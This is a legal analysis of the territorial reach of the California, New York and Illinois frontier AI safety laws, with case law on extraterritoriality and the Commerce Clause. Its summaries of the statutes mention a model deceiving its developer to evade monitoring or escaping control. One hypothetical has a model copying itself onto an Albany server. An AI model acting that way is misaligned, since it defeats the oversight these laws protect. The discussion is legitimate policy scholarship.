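# How far US state frontier AI laws reach developers in other states and abroad

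## What do the California and New York laws require, and of whom?

Frontier AI laws impose disclosure and reporting duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Three US states have passed one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law. Whether a company is covered depends on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue, not on its location. People in San Francisco and Brooklyn can use a model that was trained in Texas or Beijing. Whether a state may regulate that model's developer depends first on what the statute requires and which companies it covers.

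### From SB 1047 to three state laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill from the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers would have had to build in a full shutdown capability before training began, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group.

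Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the report's recommendations, and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes. Legislators removed whistleblower protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025.

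New York started from a stricter text. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed a chapter amendment, which New York governors use to make changes negotiated around the time they sign a bill. The amendment replaced the original article with one that drops the ban on risky releases and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment also adopted California's revenue test, cut penalties to a tenth of their former size, and set a start date in January 2027.

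Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definitions and penalties closely follow New York's, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, an idea California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in 2028. The firm regards the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will offer them in those states and everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at another law firm, describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because the definitions are nearly the same in all three states but the deadlines, filings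 and audits differ.

### Whom the laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California act in an online archive of AI laws, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a *foundation model* as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

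A *frontier developer* is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power, 10^26 operations. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to reach that threshold, even if it has nothing to release yet. This wording seems to exclude a firm that uses little computing power to fine-tune another company's frontier model, because the firm has not itself used 10^26 operations. That reading is arguable, because the counting rule includes the original training run and does not specify who must have carried it out.

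A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a common owner with it. Neither act limits the revenue to AI products or to sales in the state. A small laboratory inside a large conglomerate is therefore a large frontier developer even if its models have earned no revenue, while an independent laboratory with the same model and staff may not be. A developer's status can change from year to year.

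To *deploy* a frontier model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", whether or not the developer charges for access. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, such as access for an outside tester. The words "modification" and "copying" especially fit the release of open weights, in which a developer posts a trained model's numerical parameters for anyone to download and run.

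These thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them, though an earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation.

New York's act has two express limits on its scope that California's lacks. It exempts the state's Empire AI consortium, as well as accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and it applies only to models with a connection to New York.

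### What the developers must do

Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which both acts define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The statutory text also requires the model to do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer presents the scale of harm and the three kinds of conduct as if any one were enough, which makes the category look considerably broader than it is.

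| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Before or at deployment | Same |
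| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
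| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also about compliance with their framework | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same |

The central requirement is the framework, in which a large developer explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and when it brings in outside assessors. The developer writes these rules for itself, and the Assembly committee's analysis stresses that SB 53 prescribes no particular standard. Once the framework is public, the developer must follow it, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate. The two states' frameworks are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical, but the wording differs. California requires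 a developer to say how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives a New York prosecutor a slightly stronger case when a framework is vague.

The transparency report is less demanding. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic information, such as its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card, the fact sheet that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

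Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. Four kinds of event count as a *critical safety incident*. Three involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

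Only the transparency report requirement depends on deployment. The framework, the summaries of internal use, the incident reports and the rule against misleading statements can all apply to a company that has released nothing and uses its model only internally. This matters for the laws' territorial reach because internal use may take place entirely in another state or country.

Unlike New York, California prohibits frontier developers of any size from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Developers also may not use contracts to stop them from reporting. New York alone requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state office.

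The laws are based on the theory that the companies hold most of the technical knowledge. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduces a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes SB 53 as an act that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to check their claims. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of all three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

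### Who can be fined

In both states, the Attorney General can sue a developer for a civil penalty on four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on the violation's severity. Neither act explains how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a framework that stays unpublished for a year is one violation or many.

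These penalties fall only on large frontier developers. If an independent start-up with $80 million in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold and releases it to Californians without a transparency report, it breaks SB 53, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under that law. If a parent company with $5 billion in revenue owned the start-up, the same omission could bring a fine of up to $1 million. The gap is unlikely to be a drafting error, since both legislatures wrote duties for "a frontier developer" and penalties for "a large frontier developer" a few sections apart. In its findings, the California legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also acknowledges that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

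Smaller developers still face some legal exposure. In California, employees protected by the whistleblower rules can sue any frontier developer, obtain an injunction and recover their legal fees. Both acts also preserve rights and remedies under other law, so a prosecutor could try to use a general statute on unfair or deceptive business practices. A court might reject this argument because the legislature chose to fine only large companies and a general statute should not override that choice. New York's act does not allow private lawsuits under it. The state office can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, but only large frontier developers must file one.

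The fines are modest even for these companies. A company just above the revenue threshold would lose 0.2% of a year's revenue if it paid California's maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and the prospect of litigation probably matter more to the biggest developers than the fine.

### Three separate powers

Before an Attorney General can collect a penalty from a developer outside the state, the state needs three powers. It must be able to validly make rules for that developer (prescriptive jurisdiction). Its courts must have power over the developer (adjudicative jurisdiction). And it must be able to enforce the judgment (enforcement jurisdiction), which usually means finding money or property that a court can order someone to hand over. People often call all three "jurisdiction", which causes much confusion about the reach of state AI laws.

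A state can have one kind of power over a company without having another. A company headquartered in Los Angeles can be sued in California's courts over almost anything it does, but California does not set the speed limit for the company's trucks in Nevada.

The opposite case matters more for developers abroad. A woman from Tijuana drives into San Diego, gets a speeding ticket and goes home to Mexico. California could set the speed limit for her because she was on its road, and its traffic court can hear the case because she committed the offense there. But if she ignores the fine and has no wages, bank account or other property in the United States, California has nothing to seize, and its officers have no authority in Tijuana. She still broke the law and owes the fine, and California would have a better chance of collecting it if she drove back across the border or took a job in San Diego.

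## What connection with the state must a developer or model have?

Before a court considers whether the Constitution lets a state regulate an AI developer in another state or country, it has to decide whether the legislature meant the law to apply to that developer. Courts usually start with the statute's wording because a narrow reading can make the constitutional question unnecessary. They look for a *territorial link*, meaning a connection with the state, such as training, deployment, operation or business there, that brings a developer or model under its law. New York's RAISE Act contains such a link, but California's SB 53 does not.

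### SB 53 mentions no place

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of the text, none of the act's definitions, including that of a frontier developer, has a geographical limit. The "third party" to whom a developer deploys a model could be anywhere, and so could the deaths or damage in the definition of catastrophic risk. Although the legislature is very unlikely to have expected it, a literal reading requires a Chinese company whose revenue is above the act's threshold to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments, even if it trains its frontier model in Hangzhou and uses it only in its own offices.

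The act refers to California elsewhere, but never to limit who must comply. The findings mention the state's lead in AI and the technology's benefits for Californians. The whistleblower provisions allow an employee to seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the person "resides or transacts business", which determines only which county's court hears the petition. The closing section sets two limits, neither of them geographical. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

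The legislative history adds little. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained who would have to comply only in terms of computing power and revenue. The committee also listed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a modern frontier model. California's lawyers could cite this as a sign that legislators had foreign developers in mind, but it is weak evidence because the list comes from a primer on the technology and R1 took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

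Law firms describe the reach of SB 53 differently. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) found no specific language in SB 53 about a developer's activity within California, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) repeated the point after Illinois passed its law. However, A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* says SB 53 applies to developers that train, or start to train, frontier models "in California". A&O Shearman concludes that New York's law, which also covers deployment, may therefore reach further.

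DLA Piper is right about the text, since SB 53's definitions nowhere say that training must take place in California. Adding that requirement would produce odd results. The act would not cover a San Francisco laboratory that rented a training cluster in Texas, but it would cover a Texas laboratory that rented one in Fresno, even if the laboratory had no other business in California. A&O Shearman's reading might still be defensible as a prediction of how a court would narrow the act, but a court would have little reason to make the place of training the only link, because deploying a model is what triggers the duty to publish a transparency report.

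### The same argument over SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already complained that it required no connection with California. In a letter to Senator Wiener that August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any contact with the state.

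Wiener understood his bill differently. OpenAI, which opposed it, had suggested that companies would leave California to avoid its requirements. Wiener called this a "tired argument" and replied that the bill would still apply to businesses offering their services to Californians, wherever they had their headquarters (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz could not find that territorial link in the bill, and Wiener did not put one into SB 53 the following year. His remark would carry little weight in court, because it concerned an earlier bill that never became law, and California judges rarely treat one legislator's account of a bill as evidence of what the whole legislature intended.

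Andreessen Horowitz's letter complained that the bill overreached because it had no connection with California. It also complained that the bill would not regulate developers outside California at all, so companies could escape it by moving. These complaints are hard to reconcile. The firm relied on the presumption that state law does not apply outside the state, and if that presumption confined the bill to California, the bill did not overreach.

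The letter also conflated the presumption with constitutional limits on a state's power. The presumption helps a court decide what a legislature meant, and the legislature can override it with clear wording. The constitutional limits apply however clear the wording is.

### How California courts fill the gap

The leading California case on the presumption is *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), in which a worker injured in Alaska sought compensation under California's workers' compensation law and lost. The California Supreme Court accepted that a state might have power to regulate some events beyond its borders, but it would not assume that the legislature had used that power unless the intention was "clearly expressed" or could reasonably be inferred from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history. California's Labor Code now expressly covers people hired in the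 state who are injured elsewhere, which is the sort of wording the court had looked for.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the same court focused on where the regulated conduct took place. Oracle, then headquartered in California, employed instructors who lived in Arizona and Colorado and sometimes worked in California. The court applied California's overtime law to the full days and weeks they worked in the state. But it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime they worked in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to treat them as exempt from overtime. The court reasoned that adopting a mistaken policy was not unlawful unless Oracle also failed to pay the overtime due. Andreessen Horowitz's letter cites a similar later appeals court decision, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), which refused to apply California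 labor law to a non-resident's work in other states although the employee periodically worked in California.

The California Supreme Court took a more flexible approach in *Oman v. Delta Air Lines* (2020), a case about flight attendants who worked in California for only a few hours at a time. It held that when a course of conduct crosses state lines, courts should ask which connections with California are enough to trigger the particular provision. The answer can differ between provisions.

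A court would have to apply the same analysis to each of SB 53's duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available. If Californians get access, much of the relevant conduct touches California, so the presumption against extraterritoriality is a weak objection. It is also a weak objection when a developer aims a misleading safety statement at customers in the state. The safety framework is a harder case, because the developer must follow it as well as publish it, and the training and testing it governs may all happen in Texas.

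The summaries of risk from internal use are harder still, since the model, the staff and the tests may all be outside California. The state's Attorney General could argue that the act only requires developers to send a document to a California agency, and that a developer who fails to send it commits the violation in California, where the document was due. That argument is too broad, because it would let a legislature get around the presumption in any field by demanding reports to its own agencies about events elsewhere.

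California's best argument for a wide reading is based on the act's purpose and subject matter, which *North Alaska Salmon* allows a court to consider. The act deals with harms that cross state lines. A pathogen made in Nevada with a model's help could kill people in Los Angeles, and the risk would be no smaller if the developer were based in Austin. The legislature's findings call for reporting by "frontier developers" in general, without singling out those in California. A developer could reply that a wider reach would serve the purpose of almost any public safety law, so if purpose alone were enough, the presumption would rarely exclude anything.

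The act also requires courts to "liberally" construe it "to effectuate its purposes". This helps the state in close cases, such as whether a free trial counts as deployment, but it is a doubtful basis for worldwide reach. California's consumer privacy statute contains almost the same sentence, yet its drafters added a separate requirement that a company do business in California, as did the drafters of the state's climate disclosure laws. Evidently they did not treat a liberal-construction clause as a substitute for a territorial rule. The comparison can also help the state, because it shows that the legislature knows how to write a business test and left one out of SB 53. But under *North Alaska Salmon* an omission normally counts against extraterritorial reach, and a court would want affirmative evidence that the legislature intended it.

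A court would probably adopt a middle reading, in which SB 53 applies to developers that operate in California or make frontier models available to people there. Wiener claimed a similar reach for SB 1047, and this reading would reduce the conflict with constitutional limits on regulating conduct in other states. If a court found that the act went too far in a particular case, such as one involving a Texas laboratory, the severability clause would preserve the act's other applications.

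The middle reading also leaves unclear whether the act covers models that a developer does not release. Suppose a Texas laboratory sells one frontier model to Californians and keeps a more powerful one for its own researchers. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the risk from internal use of "its frontier models", without distinguishing those it sells from those it keeps. That wording favors covering both models once the developer falls under the act, but the presumption favors covering only the model that Californians can use. This matters because the unreleased model may be the more dangerous of the two.

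### New York's link runs through the model

New York's territorial test is in section 1425 of the RAISE Act. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" within the state. The model itself must have one of these links to New York. If it does, its developer comes under the act even without an office in the state, but a Manhattan headquarters alone is not enough. The test applies to each model separately. If the Texas laboratory with two models offered only one of them in New York, its unreleased model would stay outside the act unless someone developed or operated it there.

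*Developed* presumably covers more than the training run. If engineers in Brooklyn prepare the data for a model trained on a cluster in Texas, part of the development happens in New York. The phrase "in part" sets no minimum, so one remote employee there might be enough, although a court could disregard a trivial contribution.

The act defines *deployed* without specifying where deployment happens. When a company in Texas gives a customer in Buffalo access to a model over the internet, it could be deploying the model in Texas, where it grants access, or in Buffalo, where the customer receives it. The phrase "in part" helps here because a transaction with one end in Buffalo takes place at least partly in New York.

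*Operating* is not defined. Courts try to give each word in a statute its own meaning, and deployment already covers access for outsiders, so "operating" most naturally includes a developer's internal use. It is less clear whether a model operates where the chips are, where the user is, or where an AI agent carries out its actions. A model that runs in an Oregon data center for a bank's staff in New York is operating in New York if the user's location counts, but only in Oregon if the chips' location counts. A model that escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto a server in Albany would be operating in New York under almost any interpretation, even if it previously had no connection with the state.

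Section 1425 also leaves open who must be operating the model. If a stranger downloads a model and runs it in Albany, the model is operating in New York even though its developer has done nothing there. Section 1428, by contrast, depends on the developer's own actions in New York. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the supervising office's costs before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state. A company could therefore fall under the rest of the law because of what other people do with its model, without having to file the statement.

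The statement mostly identifies the company. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text of section 1428, requires a large developer to give its principal place of business and the address of each New York office, so legislators evidently expected filings from companies based elsewhere. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and every developer must name three contacts for official inquiries. Section 1428 does not provide for the office to reject a developer on safety grounds, so the filing falls short of a license. But the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see who has not.

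Section 1428 is carelessly drafted in two places. Its daily penalty applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model in part" in New York without filing, but the act defines a large frontier developer and not a large frontier model. The penalty clause also omits "in whole", so if read literally it would not cover a company that did everything in New York. A court would probably treat both omissions as drafting errors.

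New York could clarify some of this without new legislation, because section 1429 lets the office adopt rules implementing the act. The office could define "operating", though a court could reject a definition that does not fit the statute. California's agencies have no comparable power under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal reporting standards count as equivalent, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the size and computing thresholds, but neither can specify what connection with California a developer or model must have.

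### How New York courts read "in this state"

New York courts also presume that state law does not apply outside the state, but section 1425 makes that presumption less important. It would mainly affect how courts read the unclear words. Two decisions of the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, are useful guides because they concern other parts of the General Business Law, which contains the RAISE Act.

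*Goshen v. Mutual Life Insurance Co. of New York* (2002) concerned a ban on deceptive business practices "in this state". A Florida resident had bought a life insurance policy in Florida and argued that the insurer had devised its misleading sales campaign in New York. The court rejected his claim because the transaction that deceived the customer had to take place in New York. It worried that a looser reading could extend the statute nationwide or even globally.

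On this approach, a Texas company that sells model access to a customer in Buffalo deploys its model in New York, because the customer's side of the transaction takes place there. *Goshen* would be less help to a company that planned its model in New York and trained it elsewhere. The deceptive practices statute did not cover planning alone, but the RAISE Act expressly covers models developed partly in the state.

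In *Global Reinsurance Corp. v. Equitas Ltd.* (2012), the New York branch of a German reinsurer claimed under New York's antitrust statute that companies in the London market had conspired to restrict competition in handling claims. The court held that the statute did not reach a conspiracy in London merely because the injured business was in New York. The court would have required a very close connection between the conspiracy and harm to competition in the state. Similarly, the chance that a model in Texas will one day harm New Yorkers should not bring it under the RAISE Act. Section 1425 supports this reading because it does not mention harm in New York as a link to the state.

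The decision also gives foreign developers an argument against a broad reading of "operating". They could say that a few New York users they never sought out are as incidental as the reinsurer's office was. The argument is weaker under the RAISE Act than it was in *Global Reinsurance*, because the antitrust statute had no equivalent of the Act's phrase "in whole or in part".

### Illinois combines both designs

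Most of the Illinois act's duties resemble California's, but its filing rule resembles New York's. As DLA Piper points out, the act sets no general threshold for a developer's activity in the state, but it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois. In the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text, the filing section contains the words "in this State", while the sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports have no such limit.

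Illinois could argue that legislators who wrote a territorial limit into one section must have meant to leave it out of the others. California could not make this argument, because SB 53 has no territorially limited duty to compare with the rest. The argument is reasonable, but the Illinois Supreme Court presumes that state laws do not apply outside Illinois. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), it limited the state's consumer fraud law to transactions "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A developer would argue that a limit in one section is not, by itself, a clear statement that the other sections apply everywhere.

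### Five developers under the two acts

The table applies the California and New York statutes to five hypothetical companies. Each is a large frontier developer that trains its models where it is based and has no staff or computers elsewhere unless the table lists them. The results concern only what the statutes cover, not whether the Constitution permits that coverage or whether a court could hear the case.

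| Developer | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco laboratory selling nationwide | Covered on any reading | Covered for models it offers in New York; must file a disclosure statement |
| Texas laboratory selling nationwide | Covered by the literal text, and probably after a court applies the presumption; less certain for models it keeps to itself | Covered for models it offers in New York; must file |
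| Texas laboratory using its model only internally | Covered by the literal text, but the presumption probably excludes it | Not covered, unless part of the development or operation takes place in New York |
| European laboratory selling to US customers | Probably covered if it has customers in California | Covered if it has customers in New York; must file |
| Chinese laboratory that only uploads weights | Provisional: the literal text fits, but the presumption may exclude it | Provisional: depends on the meaning of "deployed" and "operating" |

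California's law clearly covers the San Francisco laboratory, even if it rents its training cluster in another state, because the laboratory decides how to manage risk, employs people and makes sales in California. New York's law covers it because New Yorkers can use its models.

Both Texas laboratories might want to avoid coverage. Under the RAISE Act, the selling laboratory could withdraw its model from New York and block users there, but it would also have to keep all development and operation out of the state. If a few people evaded the block, there might be a dispute about "in part", but the laboratory would have a good argument that it had not made the model available to them. Under SB 53's literal text, withdrawing a product would not end coverage, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model. If courts adopt the middle reading, leaving the California market and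 having no operations there would probably be enough.

The two acts differ most in how they treat a laboratory that uses its model only internally. The text of California's act applies to the laboratory, except for the transparency report, but the outcome depends on whether a court finds the act's purpose strong enough to overcome a presumption. New York's act does not cover the laboratory unless some fact connects it to the state, such as an engineer who works on the model from home in Queens.

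Under the text of both acts, it makes no difference that the European laboratory is based abroad. New York defines a person to include any company, corporation or "other nongovernmental organization", with no requirement that it be American, and both acts count worldwide revenue. How the laboratory sells its model could matter more. If it licenses the model to a cloud company in Virginia, which then offers it to businesses in New York, the laboratory could argue that it deployed the model only in Virginia. That argument might exempt it from the disclosure statement requirement, which depends on its own conduct in New York. It would not exempt the model from section 1425, which does not specify who must deploy the model.

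The Chinese laboratory's entries can only be provisional. Uploading weights for anyone to download fits the shared definition of "deploy" well. But the laboratory might upload them from Hangzhou to a website it does not run, without choosing any customer or charging anyone in the United States. A California court would have to decide whether making a model available to the whole world includes making it available in California. A New York court would have to decide whether a public upload counts as deployment in New York, and whether the model is "operating" there if New Yorkers run their own copies.

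## Can a state regulate how an AI model is built somewhere else?

The wording of a state law shows whom the legislature meant to cover, but a court must then ask whether the Constitution allows the state to cover them. This is a question of *legislative reach*, meaning the people and conduct that a state's law may validly govern. A state can usually set conditions on a product that a company offers to the state's residents, wherever the company makes it. It usually cannot regulate a business that operates entirely in another state and has no connection with the regulating state. Frontier AI laws fall between these two cases, because a developer can train a model in one state and offer it in all fifty.

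No clause of the Constitution expressly bans *extraterritorial regulation*, a state's regulation of conduct outside its borders. Challengers have mostly relied on the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a limit on state interference with interstate commerce that courts infer from Congress's power to regulate it. The doctrine's central rule forbids states to protect local businesses from outside competitors. Under the doctrine, courts can also strike down a law that treats local and outside businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test known as *Pike* balancing. For most of the 20th century, the doctrine also seemed to include a separate rule against regulating commerce in other states.

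### From milk prices to pork

That rule is usually traced to *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935). New York required milk dealers to pay the state's farmers a minimum price. To stop dealers from buying cheaper milk in Vermont, it barred them from selling out-of-state milk unless the farmer had received the New York minimum. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction because New York had no power to "project its legislation" into Vermont by regulating the price paid there.

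In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Illinois law that let a state official block a takeover offer for a company with certain links to Illinois, even if every shareholder lived elsewhere. Four justices objected that the law directly regulated transactions that took place wholly outside the state. A majority struck down the law on other grounds, but only those four supported this reasoning, so it did not bind later courts.

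Two cases about alcohol followed. In *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), New York required distillers to affirm each month that their prices in the state were no higher than their prices elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. The Court struck down both laws. In *Healy*, it held broadly that a state could not apply its statute to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State", and that courts should look at a law's practical effect.

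Read literally, that language threatened many ordinary laws. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's Proposition 12. Voters approved the measure in 2018 to ban the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farms that would have to change were in other states. Two farm groups argued for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere.

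All nine justices rejected the proposed rule, although they disagreed about *Pike* balancing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the Court's opinion, reinterpreted the milk, liquor and beer cases as cases about protectionism, in which each state had tied its prices to prices elsewhere to take away outsiders' competitive advantage. He read their broad statements about practical effects in that context. Gorsuch also pointed out that many state laws, "maybe most", affect behavior elsewhere. For example, state income taxes lead people to move, and environmental rules influence where companies build factories.

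A state law is not invalid merely because it leads an AI developer to change how it trains or tests models everywhere. Before 2023, a developer could have made a credible case against a law on that basis alone.

### What the Court left open

The pork producers had conceded that Proposition 12 regulated only products that companies chose to sell in California, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether a state may directly regulate a business in another state. In a footnote, the Court distinguished the Illinois takeover law in *MITE* because that law had directly governed deals made in other states by people with "no connection" to Illinois. The Court did not overrule *MITE* or adopt its reasoning. It noted that some people think such laws raise a problem more under the "horizontal separation of powers", the division of authority among equal states, than under the Commerce Clause.

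Gorsuch gave two examples of laws that would go too far. A state cannot exempt another state's residents from that other state's taxes. It also cannot prosecute an outsider for acts elsewhere if those acts were not intended to cause harm within the state or did not cause any. The second example, from the criminal case *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), also helps states because it implies that a state may sometimes punish conduct beyond its borders if the conduct was intended to cause harm within the state and did so.

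In a brief filed in the pork case, the law professor Lea Brilmayer (2022) distinguished between regulating a product and regulating its producer. She argued that whether or not California could regulate imported pork, it certainly could not regulate pig farming in Nevada. *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates the same idea with tobacco. Michigan could ban the importation of cigarettes but not their manufacture in North Carolina.

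Almost everyone accepts some territorial limit on a state's power to legislate, but the legal source of that limit is uncertain. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the dormant Commerce Clause no longer supplies it, which raises the question of which provision does. Schmitt, in the William & Mary Law Review, also thinks the clause's extraterritoriality doctrine is over. But he cites an 1882 decision for the rule that a state can legislate only with reference to its own jurisdiction, so on his view the end of the doctrine would not give states unlimited power.

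The Due Process Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause may limit a state's power to regulate AI development elsewhere. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), Kansas courts had applied Kansas law to royalty claims on gas leases across the country, although more than 99% of the leases had no apparent connection with Kansas. The Supreme Court held that a state needs significant contacts with a claim before applying its own law to it. This requirement is easy to satisfy. According to *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, due process places only minimal restraints on civil liability for lawful conduct in other states. A developer with no contacts with the state could still invoke *Shutts* without relying on the Commerce Clause.

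### How lower courts have used the opening

Lower courts still apply the extraterritoriality rule. Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, finds that they no longer examine a law's practical effects and instead ask whether it "directly" regulates commerce wholly outside the state.

The most important example is the Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), which the O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes as one of the first major appellate rulings on the subject since the pork case. Minnesota had prohibited manufacturers from excessively raising the prices of generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. But manufacturers usually sell in bulk to national wholesalers rather than to patients, and neither the manufacturers in the case nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies.

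Minnesota argued that its law applied only to drugs that ended up in Minnesota, but conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if some of those drugs later reached a Minnesota patient. The Eighth Circuit held that the law therefore probably controlled prices outside the state, which is unconstitutional. It compared the law to the Illinois takeover law and rejected the argument that a challenger must always prove discrimination. The court upheld a preliminary injunction and refused to rehear the case in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025).

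The Minnesota and California laws both concerned products that reached people in the state, but they regulated different transactions. California regulated the sale of pork in California, while Minnesota regulated an earlier sale between two out-of-state parties. An AI law is easier to defend if the developer's duty arises when it offers a model to residents than if it arises because a model eventually reached them.

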